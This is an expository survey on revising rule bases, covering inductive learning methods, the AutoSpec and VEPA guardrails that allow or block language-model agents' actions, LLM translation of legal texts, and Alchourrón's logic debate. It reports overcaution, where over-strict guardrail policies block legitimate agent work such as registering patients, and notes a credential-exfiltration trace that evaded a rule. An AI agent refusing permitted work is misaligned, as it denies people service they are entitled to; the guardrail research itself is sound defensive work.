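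Additional cases help narrow down an exception only to the extent that they resemble the exceptional case. Suppose the log holds ten facts about the day-5 call. The exception could require any combination of them, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, all of which fit the call. A rightly refused request that shares m of the ten facts eliminates the 2ᵐ candidates that require only shared facts. An advertiser's request that shares two facts eliminates four candidates. A request that shares nine, and differs only because there was no emergency, eliminates 512, and every remaining candidate requires an emergency.

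The staff don't have to wait for such a near miss. They can ask whether they would have sent the list if there had been no emergency, and label the invented case.

### Revising a specification from use cases

In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) built a method for designing rules from use cases. A designer writes each *use case* as a sequence of events and the outcome the rules should give. A solver runs the current rules on it. If the outcome is wrong, a learner proposes revisions and the designer picks one. The use cases also serve as regression tests for later revisions.

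The method first rewrites the existing rules so that a learner can edit them. Each condition gets a switch that a learned fact can turn off, and each rule gets a "not exception" clause. The learner can then delete conditions, delete rules, add exceptions or add new rules, and it looks for the revision with the fewest edits. A final step turns the result back into ordinary rules.

An exception with two independent conditions becomes two rules at this last step. The hospital gets one rule that refuses patient data when there is no emergency and another that refuses it when the item is not an allergy list. Narrowing the condition in defeasible logic gives the same two rules, but these avoid its gap because negation as failure treats "not an emergency" as true whenever nobody has recorded one. An advertiser is therefore still refused.

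Corapi and colleagues tested the method on a file-sharing network. Members must share a block of a file before they download another, unless they have VIP status. The designer made a typing error in the rule that recognises downloads and left out the VIP exemption. The use case contained six downloads, and only the last, by Alice, should have been a violation.

The learner's first revision satisfied the use case but was wrong. It correctly added "not VIP" to the rule that withdraws a member's permission after each download, but it deleted the condition containing a typing error instead of correcting it. The revised rules then produced spurious violations at every step, which the use case allowed because it ruled out only particular violations. The designer noticed them in the output and changed the expected outcome to "no violations except Alice's last download", adding that this download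 should count as misuse. The learner then took 23 seconds to repair the typing error and write a missing rule that turns violations into misuse.

Corapi and colleagues also showed that the revisions converge on the intended rules if the designer eventually supplies every relevant use case and the intended rules are in the hypothesis space. They call this an ideal case. With fewer use cases, someone has to read the output, as the designer did here.

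### Judging cases by a higher set of rules

People don't need to label the cases if a higher authority's rules can judge them. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) wrote a program that revises one institution's rules until they comply with those of another. In his example, a project that collects sound measurements from people's phones requires participants to share their location on request, but the government forbids imposing this duty on children under 14.

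King ran both sets of rules on a short sequence of events in which the project asks a child for his location. The program then searched for changes to the project's rules that would remove the breach. One of several equally small changes added the condition that the participant is not a child. The project also banned participants from switching off their microphones, even in private places, where the government forbids such a ban. The program proposed two new rules, one that lifts the ban when a participant enters a private place and one that restores it when the participant leaves.

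Deleting the ban would have been a smaller edit, but the program chose to add two rules because King measures a change by how many consequences it alters, not by how many rules. This measure addresses a problem that also arose with contraction and priorities, where the smallest edit was not the one that changed the fewest answers.

However, the program counts consequences only for the events it receives. Suppose a health ministry prohibited hospitals from banning the release of allergy lists in emergencies, and the hospital ran King's program on the day-5 call alone. Deleting rule 2 would change no more consequences than adding an exception, and King's tie-breaker favours deletions over additions, so the program could propose opening the whole archive. If the hospital added an advertiser's request to the sequence, deletion would change more consequences than the exception. King also had to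 resolve the breaches one at a time and test the revisions together afterwards, because the full search was too large.

### AutoSpec: learning from annotated agent sessions

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies inductive logic programming to agents that run on language models. These agents often come with safety rules written by experts, such as a rule that blocks commands for deleting files. The rules stay fixed while the models, tools and tasks change. Users approve or reject the agent's borderline actions, which produces labels with little extra effort, and AutoSpec uses these labels to revise the rules.

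Each AutoSpec rule applies to one kind of action and combines yes-or-no conditions from a library, such as "reads credentials" or "near a danger zone". The rules flag a trace, here one agent session, if any rule fires on any event in it. People label each trace as safe or unsafe as a whole, without having to say which action was at fault. AutoSpec then repeats four steps:

1. **Mining.** It runs the current rules on all the labelled traces and collects the *false positives*, which are safe traces that the rules flag, and the *false negatives*, which are unsafe traces that they miss. The hospital's refusal on day 5 would be a false positive.
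2. **Ranking conditions.** It gives the missed unsafe traces to ILASP as positive examples and the wrongly flagged safe ones as negative examples. ILASP returns the simplest combination of conditions that separates them. AutoSpec uses this only to choose promising conditions, and scores each by how many missed traces it would catch, minus the false alarms it would add.
3. **Editing.** It builds candidate rule sets from the chosen conditions with the four operators below, sometimes combining several edits because the repair of one mistake can cause another.
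4. **Selection.** It tests every candidate on the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules.

| Operator | Edit | Kind of mistake it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Add a condition to a rule | false positives |
| AddException | Add an "unless" to a rule | false positives |
| Relax | Remove a condition from a rule | false negatives |
| AddDisjunct | Add another rule | false negatives |

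The paper illustrates the loop with a rule that blocks every network call. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a tool for installing software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. In the next round, it finds a script that the rule missed. The script reads credentials and sends them out through a separate process, which the "network call" condition does not detect. AutoSpec adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an external host. Since a rule fires on a single event, this one could miss an agent that reads the credentials in one step and sends them in another, unless its conditions account for earlier steps.

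The selection step compares candidates by F1, then by precision, then by the number of remaining mistakes, and then by the number of rules. *Precision* is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, *recall* is the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

### How well AutoSpec's rules did

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 traces, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots. They compared it with the expert rules it started from, a language model that classified traces after seeing ten labelled examples, a version of AutoSpec without inductive logic programming, and random edits. Each pair of error counts lists false positives first, then false negatives.

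| Method | Code: F1 | Code: errors | Household: F1 | Household: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec without the logic learner | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The counts don't support the paper's claim that these results come from held-out traces, which AutoSpec had not used for learning. In the household rows, recall and the number of misses imply 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in the household data. In the code rows, AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe traces and those of the other methods imply 38, so the methods cannot all have been tested on the same traces. The paper also reports the same scores, 0.980 and 0.933, for the traces used in refinement.

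Ma and colleagues got better evidence by learning rules from 70 per cent of the traces and testing them on the other 30 per cent. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the household robots. The household test had only about 30 traces, so one mistake would change F1 by about 0.02 or 0.03. Both parts came from the same datasets, so the test does not show how well the rules would work with a new model or tool, the situation that motivates AutoSpec. The safe and unsafe code traces may also have been easy to tell apart. A language model generated the safe traces from prompts for harmless operations that avoid triggering the security conditions, and AutoSpec builds its rules from such conditions.

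On a laptop, AutoSpec ran four rounds on the code traces in 20 seconds and five rounds on the household traces in 12 seconds. As a deliberate stress test, the code run started from a minimal rule that flagged nothing rather than from the expert rules. The household run started from the expert rules, and its F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.771 in the first round. It stopped because it reached the limit on rounds, so further rounds might have helped.

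The version of AutoSpec without inductive logic programming differs only in that it ranks conditions by simple coverage statistics. On the refinement traces, it reached 0.203 for code and 0.758 for the robots. Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules as much easier to modify than the language-model classifier, at 4.83 against 2.73 out of 5.

Revised rules can raise F1 while making mistakes the old rules did not. The expert rules for the household robots wrongly flagged none of the safe traces, while AutoSpec's final rules flagged four. AutoSpec accepted the final rules because they caught 32 more unsafe traces. That may be a good trade for household robots, but a hospital could not accept a patch that releases one psychiatric file in exchange for answering several ambulance crews. It would have to reject any candidate that reverses a protected decision before comparing scores.

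### Wrong labels and rare exceptions

A learner that must satisfy every example will add an exception to fit a mislabelled one. ILASP can tolerate such mistakes by searching for rules that minimise the sum of their length and a penalty for each example they fail to cover, as *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) describes. In *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, Law, Russo and Broda (2018) report that the third version of ILASP was more accurate than earlier learners on many datasets.

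The penalty has to be chosen carefully, because the first case of a real exception looks just like a labelling mistake. The learner minimises a total score, and the rule "exception if allergy list and emergency" adds 3 to it because the rule contains three statements. If each uncovered example adds 2, the learner will ignore the day-5 call. It would adopt the exception only after the agent had refused a second ambulance crew, when ignoring both cases would add 4. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) criticises some earlier methods for making no distinction between exceptions and noise. The hospital can separate the two by giving a high penalty to any case that staff have investigated. Corapi and colleagues likewise planned to attach levels of confidence to use cases.

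Labels can also conflict when nobody has made a clerical mistake. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) used ILASP to learn rules from Italian criminal judgments. A court in Bari held in 2022 that neck pain is only pain, while the Court of Cassation had treated it as an illness in 2008. The difference decides whether someone who causes it has committed the offence of personal injury. The Bari ruling is more recent, but the Court of Cassation is the higher court, so the system reports a contradiction for a person to resolve. Averaging the labels would not help here, nor would it help if two of the hospital's doctors disagreed about releasing a record.

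### Concepts that the learner does not have

A learner can build exceptions only from the conditions in its hypothesis space. Someone has to supply them, and each addition makes the search larger. For the Italian articles on beatings and personal injury, Dovier and colleagues first gave ILASP 21 candidate rules that they had written themselves, and it finished in 0.24 seconds. When they listed only the permitted conditions and let ILASP combine them, it had about 94,000 candidates and took 550 seconds. For some other groups of articles, the same approach would have exceeded the computer's memory. The short list made the search faster, but writing it already involved most of the work of drafting the exception. Dovier and colleagues also translated the articles and judgments into logic by hand, which they describe as a bottleneck.

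AutoSpec's libraries have 16 to 24 conditions for each kind of agent. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain after the last round to identify missing conditions. In the hospital, a genuine ambulance crew and an impostor might both produce the record "allergy list, emergency, ambulance crew". If staff label the first request "send" and the second "refuse", no rule over those three conditions can fit both labels, and the remaining mistake would show that a condition is missing.

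The staff could then add the condition "somebody rang the caller back". But none of the older records include a callback, and under negation as failure a missing record counts as "no", so an exception that required a callback would make the day-5 call a refusal again. Before rerunning the old cases, the staff would have to find out which of those callers they could have verified.

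## Letting a language model draft the amendment and a checker admit it

The hospital's staff could complain about the refusal in plain English before they had an exception to adopt. On a seventh view of rule change, that complaint is enough to begin a revision. A language model turns it into a formal edit, and a separate checker decides whether the edit enters the rule base. AutoSpec, by contrast, assembles its edits from a library of conditions.

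*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using a language model. The number of possible edits grows very quickly with the size of the vocabulary, and a good edit often depends on seeing what several failures have in common. If an agent has leaked confidential files to five outside addresses, the useful rule bans sending such files to any outside address, not just those five.

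A separate checker is needed because models are worse at inspecting rules than at drafting them. In tests described in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), ordinary program checks found every structural fault that the testers planted in rule bases of any size. When a rule could never apply, models reviewing code and prompts containing 64 rules noticed it in only 2 or 3 cases out of 10.

### From a complaint to a working rule

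VEPA is a *guardrail*, a program that allows or refuses each of an agent's actions before it happens. Its rules change in five steps:

1. Staff mark a past decision as right or wrong. In the hospital, they mark the day-5 refusal as wrong.
2. A small language model, the *parser*, maps the record of the case onto a *typed event*. This is a form with eight groups of fields (actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool) and a fixed list of values for each field. The day-5 event might read "allergy list", "ambulance service" and "emergency". If the record does not settle a field, the parser should enter "unknown".
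3. A larger model proposes a patch to the rules.
4. A program with no language model in it checks that the patched rules are well formed and do not conflict, and reruns old cases to look for regressions.
5. Each new rule starts to decide cases once enough labelled cases support it.

In VEPA, the model that drafts the patch receives the event and the right answer, but not the staff's reasons for calling the refusal wrong.

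A VEPA rule has a condition and a decision, either "allow" or "refuse". The condition is a list of requirements joined by "and", each stating that a field must, or must not, have one of certain values. The hospital's rule 2 fits this form, but rule 1 does not, because a rule cannot classify an allergy list as patient data. That classification has to go into the vocabulary or the parser's instructions, which the conflict check does not examine.

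A patch combines any of five edits:

| Edit | Effect | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Introduces a rule | Allow sending an allergy list outside in an emergency |
| Delete | Removes a rule | Drop rule 2 |
| Rewrite | Changes a rule's condition | Limit rule 2 to cases without an emergency |
| Split | Replaces a broad rule with narrower ones | Ban sending without an emergency, and ban sending anything except allergy lists |
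| Merge | Combines rules that give the same decision | Join separate bans on sending X-rays and scans |

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some event that the vocabulary can express would trigger both. This test is much stricter than trying only the conditions written in the rules, which missed the conflict over police officers who hold a search order but no interception order. It also rules out codes that Stolpe would accept, such as one containing the volunteer's two duties, which might one day clash.

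VEPA has no superiority relation, so the hospital cannot add rule 3 and rank it above rule 2. The checker would reject the pair and return an event that triggers both rules, in this case an allergy list leaving the hospital in an emergency. The model would then draft the amendment again with that event in its instructions. The Add and Split edits in the table would pass together because the new permission does not overlap either of the narrower bans.

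Missing information can still leave a gap in the rules. VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a ban on sending "if the context is not an emergency" also applies when nobody has recorded whether there is one, and an advertiser who asks for an allergy list is still refused. But the drafting model is instructed not to let missing information satisfy a negative condition by accident. If it responds by excluding "unknown" from the ban, no rule covers the advertiser's request, which is the same gap that appeared in the narrowed form of defeasible logic.

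### Trading repairs against regressions

The checker rejects any patch that is malformed or creates a conflict. It can still admit a patch that causes a regression, because VEPA weighs regressions against repairs.

After each round of feedback, VEPA sorts the labelled cases into those the old rules got wrong and those they got right. Starting from the old rules, it asks the model for up to 30 patches. It keeps the rule bases that no other candidate beats on both groups, and builds each new patch on one of them. It gives priority to candidates whose decisions differ from the others', so that the search does not keep refining near-copies. It shows the model the remaining failures, the regressions and any conflicts that made earlier attempts fail.

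VEPA finally scores each surviving candidate on the old failures and on the old successes, and picks the one whose lower score is highest. This can favour a patch that breaks many earlier successes to repair a few more failures. Suppose there are 10 failures and 500 earlier successes, and that each score is the share of cases decided correctly (VEPA itself uses an F1 score). Patch A repairs 9 failures and breaks 75 successes, scoring 0.90 and 0.85. Patch B repairs 7 failures and breaks 5 successes, scoring 0.70 and 0.99. VEPA chooses A, which repairs two more failures than B but breaks 70 more successes. As with AutoSpec, a hospital would have to protect certain decisions before comparing scores.

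### How a rule gains authority

A rule can pass every check and still be based on one unusual case, so VEPA keeps new rules inactive until evidence accumulates. It counts the labelled cases within a rule's scope that agree with the rule's decision (s) and those that contradict it (c). It treats all error rates as equally likely at first, so its estimate of the rule's error rate is a Beta(1 + c, 1 + s) distribution. The rule becomes active when the median of that distribution is at most 5 per cent. This takes 13 supporting cases if there are no contradictions, about 32 if there is one, and about 51 if there are two. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule again.

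The hospital's exception could not take effect until there were 13 labelled ambulance requests. The narrowed bans could take effect sooner, because every old case that falls within a rewritten rule's new scope can count toward the labelled cases it needs. In the meantime, no active rule would cover an ambulance request, and VEPA would pass it to a fallback. In the experiments, the fallback was a language model that read the event and the rules and made its own decision.

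This test of evidence suits a rule that a model has guessed from labels, but it is less suited to a rule that people enact. Managers who decide to release allergy lists in emergencies are not predicting anything that 13 cases could confirm, so they could activate the rule without the test.

The test is also lenient, because a median of 5 per cent allows up to an even chance that the true error rate is higher. Requiring 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 5 per cent would take 58 supporting cases with no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues add that the cases supporting a rule may include those that led the model to propose it, which makes the evidence look better than it is. They suggest counting only cases held back from the search or collected afterwards, though this would delay activation.

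### What VEPA's scores measure

Nguyen et al. tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded agent sessions from three benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions. VEPA started with no rules. In each round it decided a new batch of cases, then received labels for half of them and revised its rules. The scores are F1, averaged over the "allow" and "refuse" decisions and over five random orderings of the cases.

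By the final round, VEPA's active rules covered about 80 per cent of new cases on ASSEBench-Safety, 89 per cent on ASSEBench-Security and 88 per cent on ATBench. On the cases that the rules covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, only 0.02 above the best competitor, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above it. Further tests mixed the three benchmarks and compared VEPA with LiSA and AGrail, two guardrails that keep their policies as notes in ordinary language:

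| Mixed cases | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 rounds, a tenth of the labels reversed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 10 rounds, labels for only 5 per cent of cases | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

VEPA's lead is consistent, though at 30 rounds the scores varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between orderings, more than the gap between VEPA and LiSA. VEPA's updates also reversed the smallest share of previously correct decisions, 3.8 per cent, against 8.5 per cent for LiSA and 12.7 per cent for RIPPER, an older program that learns rules without a language model.

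For the three separate benchmarks and the first two rows of the table, the scores count only cases that VEPA's active rules covered. The competitors were scored on the same cases, so the comparison is fair, but VEPA's rules selected those cases. In a further test, the fallback model handled the uncovered cases, and VEPA still did best.

With roughly balanced decisions, an F1 between 0.76 and 0.86 means that about 14 to 24 per cent of the rules' decisions were wrong. The rules had qualified on an estimated error rate of 5 per cent. Part of the difference arises because early mistakes stay in the running score, but reused evidence and parsing errors probably contribute too.

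VEPA's developers tested its parts by removing or replacing them one at a time, counting every uncovered case as a mistake. Removing the checker lowered F1 by 0.13. F1 fell by only 0.04 when they replaced the search with one that kept only the latest candidate, and by 0.03 when they dropped the evidence requirement and activated every rule immediately.

None of the checks covers the parser. VEPA always reaches the same decision on the same typed event, but whenever the parser mistakes an impostor for an ambulance crew, it will trigger the exception. The vocabulary is also fixed, so if it has no field for emergencies, the drafting model can only propose its best alternative and explain what it could not express.

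### How accurately models write norms

Getting a rule's form right is becoming easy. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a model drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five separate runs, and every final rule passed six hidden test cases. Three passed at once, and two first needed the same punctuation error fixed. The wording of the error message affected repairs. Starting from the same faulty drafts, a model repaired 5 of 10 at the first request when told that a semicolon was expected, and all 10 when told exactly what to change.

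Getting the content right is harder. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate 22 passages on complaint handling from Australia's telecommunications consumer code into defeasible logic with added markers for obligation, prohibition and permission. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1.

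Human evaluation used six questions. The first asks whether the rules cover everything in the passage, and a "no" halves the score. The other five apply to each rule in turn:

- Is it valid in form?
- Does it say something the passage supports?
- Is it correctly marked as an obligation, prohibition or permission?
- Are its conditions right?
- Do its terms have clear names, reused where appropriate?

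A rule that fails one question fails all the later ones. A rule with the wrong conditions can therefore still score three out of five, even though it would decide some cases wrongly, so the study also reported how many passages the models translated perfectly.

In a comparison with 52 rules written by experts, o3 wrote 57 rules in the basic setup. Of these, 44 had the same conclusion as an expert rule, but only 36 also had the same conditions. A version of GPT-4o trained on 44 other passages also matched 36 expert rules, and it wrote only 45. Both models therefore matched 69 per cent of the expert rules, and no setup did better. The models labelled obligations, prohibitions and permissions correctly throughout this comparison, so most of the difficulty lay in the conditions and in deciding what needed a rule.

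Several of the errors involve exceptions. One passage forbids closing a complaint unless the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One translation gave a permission for each exception but left out the ban, and another wrote the ban with the absence of every exception among its conditions, which is the narrowed form again. Horner and colleagues count those conditions as unnecessary because the permissions already state the exceptions. But the permissions also need priority over the ban. The study left out the superiority relation, which sets that priority and is the most common device for adding an exception, because it rarely came up in the passages.

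The models also named facts inconsistently. A model might call the same fact "resolvable in 15 days" in one rule and "resolved by 15 days" in another, so a conclusion from the first rule never triggers the second. Giving the models a list of earlier names made them reuse names where they did not belong. VEPA's fixed vocabulary prevents mismatched names.

These models are now old, and newer ones will probably do better. The expert rules are also an imperfect standard. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced people independently encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. About 3 per cent of their rules agreed in meaning, and only 26 to 53 per cent did after they settled on a shared vocabulary. A model's rule that differs from one expert's may therefore be another defensible reading.

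### When coherent rules get the law wrong

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), a separate group from VEPA's, studied the European Union's data protection regulation in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. One model drafted a scenario, a rule with conditions and exceptions, and the facts of the scenario. Four other models scored the draft from 0 to 100 on its scenario, form, logic and law. Drafts that averaged above 70 went to human reviewers. Averaging is a weak filter, since a draft with three perfect scores and a zero for law would average 75 and pass.

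400 drafts passed. Six reviewers chose the 120 clearest and sorted them into good and bad, and a lawyer then checked their work. The study does not report how many fell into each group, so readers can't calculate an accuracy rate. The models did well when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions, but badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that a person breaks by doing nothing.

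In one bad case, an employer hired a medical provider to assess its machine operators. The provider could lawfully process their health data under an exception for occupational medicine. The drafted rule attached the exception to the whole programme, so it also let the employer's personnel department use the operators' anxiety scores. The hospital's patch could fail the same way if it allowed an ambulance service's billing office to use a list that the crew had lawfully received.

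In another case, a company's consent form complied with the law, and the question was whether a proposed redesign, with the advertising box already ticked, would also comply. The rule was adequate, but the model took its facts mostly from the existing form. A test of an amendment can go wrong in the same way if the model describes the situation before the change. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models sometimes extracted no facts at all, so that the rules would give the expected "no".

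Fewer studies look at amendments than at whole texts. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes using models to turn American tax amendments into software updates. The models generated ten candidate versions, and choosing the right one was a key difficulty because working out the correct result for a taxpayer takes expertise. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tests rules across successive versions of the law, including the transitional provisions that decide which version governs a case. It judges each case by the law of its date and compares the results with outside records, such as company disclosures and insurers' decisions. A hospital could use its own reviewed decisions in the same way, as long as nobody had used them to draft the patch.

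### Repairing the call instead of the rule

Sometimes the agent's action needs changing and the rule does not. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its policy fixed and looks for a similar action that the policy allows. The policy is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the rules from written customer service policies for retail, airlines and telecoms, and people corrected the drafts. When the system refuses a call, a search program tries small changes to the call and returns a changed version only with a proof that the policy allows it.

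Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded episodes from a customer-service benchmark, so the agents never received its suggestions. The policy refused 1,613 calls, 252 of them because of a value in the call, such as the wrong payment method. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of these 252, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. In a separate live test, telling agents which rule they had broken raised the share of refused actions that they later completed properly from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent.

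This approach works when the rule is right. For the ambulance crew, a permitted alternative might be to send the list to the hospital's own emergency doctor, who could then phone the crew. But if the staff want the agent to send the list directly, no change to the agent's tool call will help. In LEANGUARD's other benchmark, an overly strict fixed policy granted no permission to write to records, and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In the medical tasks, the policy even blocked agents from registering patients.

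LEANGUARD's proofs establish that the program correctly applies the Lean version of the policy, but they cannot detect a mistake in translating the written policy into Lean. Two of its rules turned out stricter than the original text, and the program refused 164 calls that broke no rule other than these two.

### Consistent rules that mean the wrong thing

The same objection applies to every system of this kind, because a checker can confirm that a patch fits the other rules but not that it matches what the person who reported the case meant. In the previous section, the emergency and ambulance versions of the hospital's exception both fitted all five labelled requests, and both would also pass VEPA's conflict and regression checks.

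Passing tests is weak evidence that a rule is correct if the tests are poor. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with a model from January 2024, in which two of four model-written rules seemed correct but were wrong. One of them passed because its test would have passed whatever the rule did. The hospital should therefore also run each new test on the old rules and check that it fails.

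Comparing a rule with an independent source gives stronger evidence. Researchers rewrote France's family benefit rules in Catala, a programming language designed around general rules with exceptions. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), this exposed a bug in the software the family benefits office was already using. A hospital with a new exception has no second implementation to compare it with, but it can have several models each write one.

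Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, turned that idea into a method. They had nine models each formalise ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions. Another model matched the concepts the trees shared, and a solver listed the smallest sets of facts on which any two trees disagreed. A model then described selected disagreements as concrete scenarios for a lawyer to judge. Trees that looked alike still disagreed on many cases. The models split about evenly over whether one provision of the EU's AI Act bans police from using AI to sort people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators also disagree on this.

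Suppose one model drafts the hospital's emergency version and another drafts the ambulance version. Three yes-or-no facts matter (allergy list, emergency, ambulance crew), which gives eight combinations. The drafts disagree on only two of them, the casualty ward's emergency request and the ambulance crew's request for paperwork. The staff would have to judge only those two cases, and their answers can become regression tests. However, the method may match concepts wrongly, and Vernie and Grabmair have no benchmark for checking the matches. The solver also finds only disagreements, so if neither draft checked whether the caller was genuine, both would treat the impostor's request the same way and the staff would not be asked about it.

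## Whether deleting, overriding and narrowing differ at the next change

If two drafts of an exception give the same answer to every request, a solver will find no disagreement between them. The hospital may still have a reason to prefer one, because somebody will edit the rules again. Views on rule change first differ over what a patch should leave in place for the next editor.

### Two codes that agree until someone amends them

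Maranhão and colleagues take their example from Brazilian criminal law. The code prohibited sexual intercourse without consent and treated anyone under 14 as unable to consent. Lawyers assumed that intercourse with a person under 14 was therefore a crime, although no article stated this. The Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to an offender in a case involving a 12-year-old. Lawyers considered the ruling contrary to the code, and in 2009 the legislature added the derived prohibition as an explicit rule.

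The survey's two codes on the age of competence, mentioned at the start, differ by such an addition. Code A protects people under 14 only through its definition of competence, while Code B also has an explicit prohibition that names the age. The two codes impose the same obligations until the legislature raises the age of competence to 16.

In Code A, the protection then extends to everyone under 16. In Code B, the explicit prohibition still specifies 14, so a defence lawyer can argue that the new age applies only to contracts and other civil acts. That argument is much weaker under Code A, because it would leave the criminal law with no age limit. Logic alone does not settle this, because Code B still implies the higher limit if the new age applies to criminal law. The two hospitals that dropped rule 1 differed more, because one had a separate ban that kept applying however the rules were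 read.

The Brazilian legislature had good reason to state a rule that already followed from others, because a court had declined to infer it. Stating a derived rule explicitly guards against this, but the copy goes out of date when the rules it was derived from change.

In the extreme case, every rule is a copy, as when Governatori and Rotolo replaced a tax code with a list of its conclusions. They proved that such a twin always reaches the same conclusions as the original theory. Once the hospital has adopted rule 3, the twin for an ambulance request would contain the unconditional rule "the list may be sent". If staff then discover that there was no emergency, the hospital's own rules ban sending the list, but the twin still permits it.

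### Editing the patched hospital rules

Suppose that a year after the patch, the hospital withdraws the emergency exception, classifies medication lists as patient data, or stops classifying allergy lists as patient data. The table shows what each change involves under the five patches, using the defeasible-logic versions of the last three. "Free" again means only that no ban follows.

| Patch | Withdraw the exception | Medication lists become patient data | Allergy lists stop being patient data |
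|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rule 1 | write rule 1 again | banned | already free |
| Drop rule 2 | write rule 2 again | free | already free |
| Add a defeater | delete the defeater | banned | free |
| Add the stronger rule 3 | delete rule 3 | banned | free, and expressly permitted in an emergency |
| Narrow rule 2 | rewrite rule 2 | banned, with gaps | free |

Deleting the defeater or rule 3 brings back the old ban at once, because rule 2 is still on the list. If rule 2 itself was deleted, someone has to find the old wording or rewrite it from memory. The recovery postulate would guarantee that the old rules could be restored, but it fails for written lists.

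A narrowed rule is easy to restore in English by deleting the "except" clause. It is harder in defeasible logic, where the narrowed rule 2 has become two rules. An editor might try to cancel the exception by adding a ban on sending allergy lists in an emergency. But if an advertiser asks for an allergy list and nobody has recorded whether there is an emergency, none of the three rules applies, so the gap created by narrowing remains.

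The narrowed rules have the same gap for medication lists as for X-rays. In an emergency, they ban sending a medication list only if someone has recorded that it is not an allergy list.

The defeater and rule 3 differ in the last column. Rule 3 mentions allergy lists and emergencies but not patient data, so its permission still holds after the reclassification. Under rule 3, an agent that needs express permission would still send the list to an ambulance crew. Under the other four patches, it would refuse unless someone wrote a new permission.

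Automatic revival can also be a drawback. When the managers delete rule 3, rule 2 applies again with its wording from day 1 but the current meaning of "patient data". If the hospital has since classified twenty more kinds of document as patient data, deleting the exception restores a ban that nobody has reviewed in that form.

### Alchourrón's case against overriding

Alchourrón had a different objection to keeping the old rule. He thought overriding it conceals a change in the law. Maranhão's *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?* (2006) reconstructs Alchourrón's reasons. The snake in the title is the wavy symbol logicians use for defeasible inference.

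The argument began with an example from the philosopher Risto Hilpinen. One norm requires punishing murderers, and another forbids punishing minors. Hilpinen thought that both norms could stand as written, because they clash only when a minor commits murder. Alchourrón replied that a judge can decide that case only by preferring one norm, and that this preference does not follow from logic. Once she has chosen, she is applying a different code, in which murderers who are not minors must be punished. Defeasible logic gives the same verdict but keeps the original norm as if nothing had changed. In Alchourrón's view, it mixes ordinary inference with a revision of the premises. The legal philosopher Bayon reports that others often make the same criticism.

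He also argued that defeasible logic gives up too much inference. An ordinary conditional allows *strengthening the antecedent*, meaning that one can add conditions freely. If patient data must not be sent, then patient data must not be sent on a Tuesday. A logic with exceptions cannot allow this in general. Alchourrón thought that it must then also give up *modus ponens*, the step from "if A, then B" and A to B. In the hospital, the argument runs as follows:

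1. Suppose that rule 2 always lets us infer the ban once we know that an item is patient data.
2. Rule 2 then implies the ordinary conditional "if the item is patient data, sending it is banned".
3. That conditional still holds if we add that there is an emergency.
4. So no emergency could ever lift the ban.

He objected in particular to Bengt Hansson's 1969 logic of conditional obligation, in which Hilpinen's two norms do not imply that adult murderers must be punished.

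Maranhão points out that some consistent logics reject strengthening and keep modus ponens, so the argument concerns what a conditional should mean and does not expose a formal error. The argument also has less force against the defeasible logic described earlier. Given an adult murderer, one can derive in that logic that the rule about minors does not apply and that he must be punished. But one cannot derive the general rule about adult murderers, which a lawyer could quote without having a case. The lack of such rules would matter more to a person who audits a code in advance than to an agent that answers one request at a time.

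Alchourrón built a defeasible conditional in which "birds fly" means that birds fly given certain unstated assumptions, such as that they are not penguins. He showed that it works just like the revised statement "birds that are not penguins fly", and did not claim that the two methods give different answers. Makinson considered this a way of constructing the logics that Alchourrón distrusted, and wrote after Alchourrón's death that he had never been able to convince him. Their remaining disagreement was over whether a reader can see that the premises have changed.

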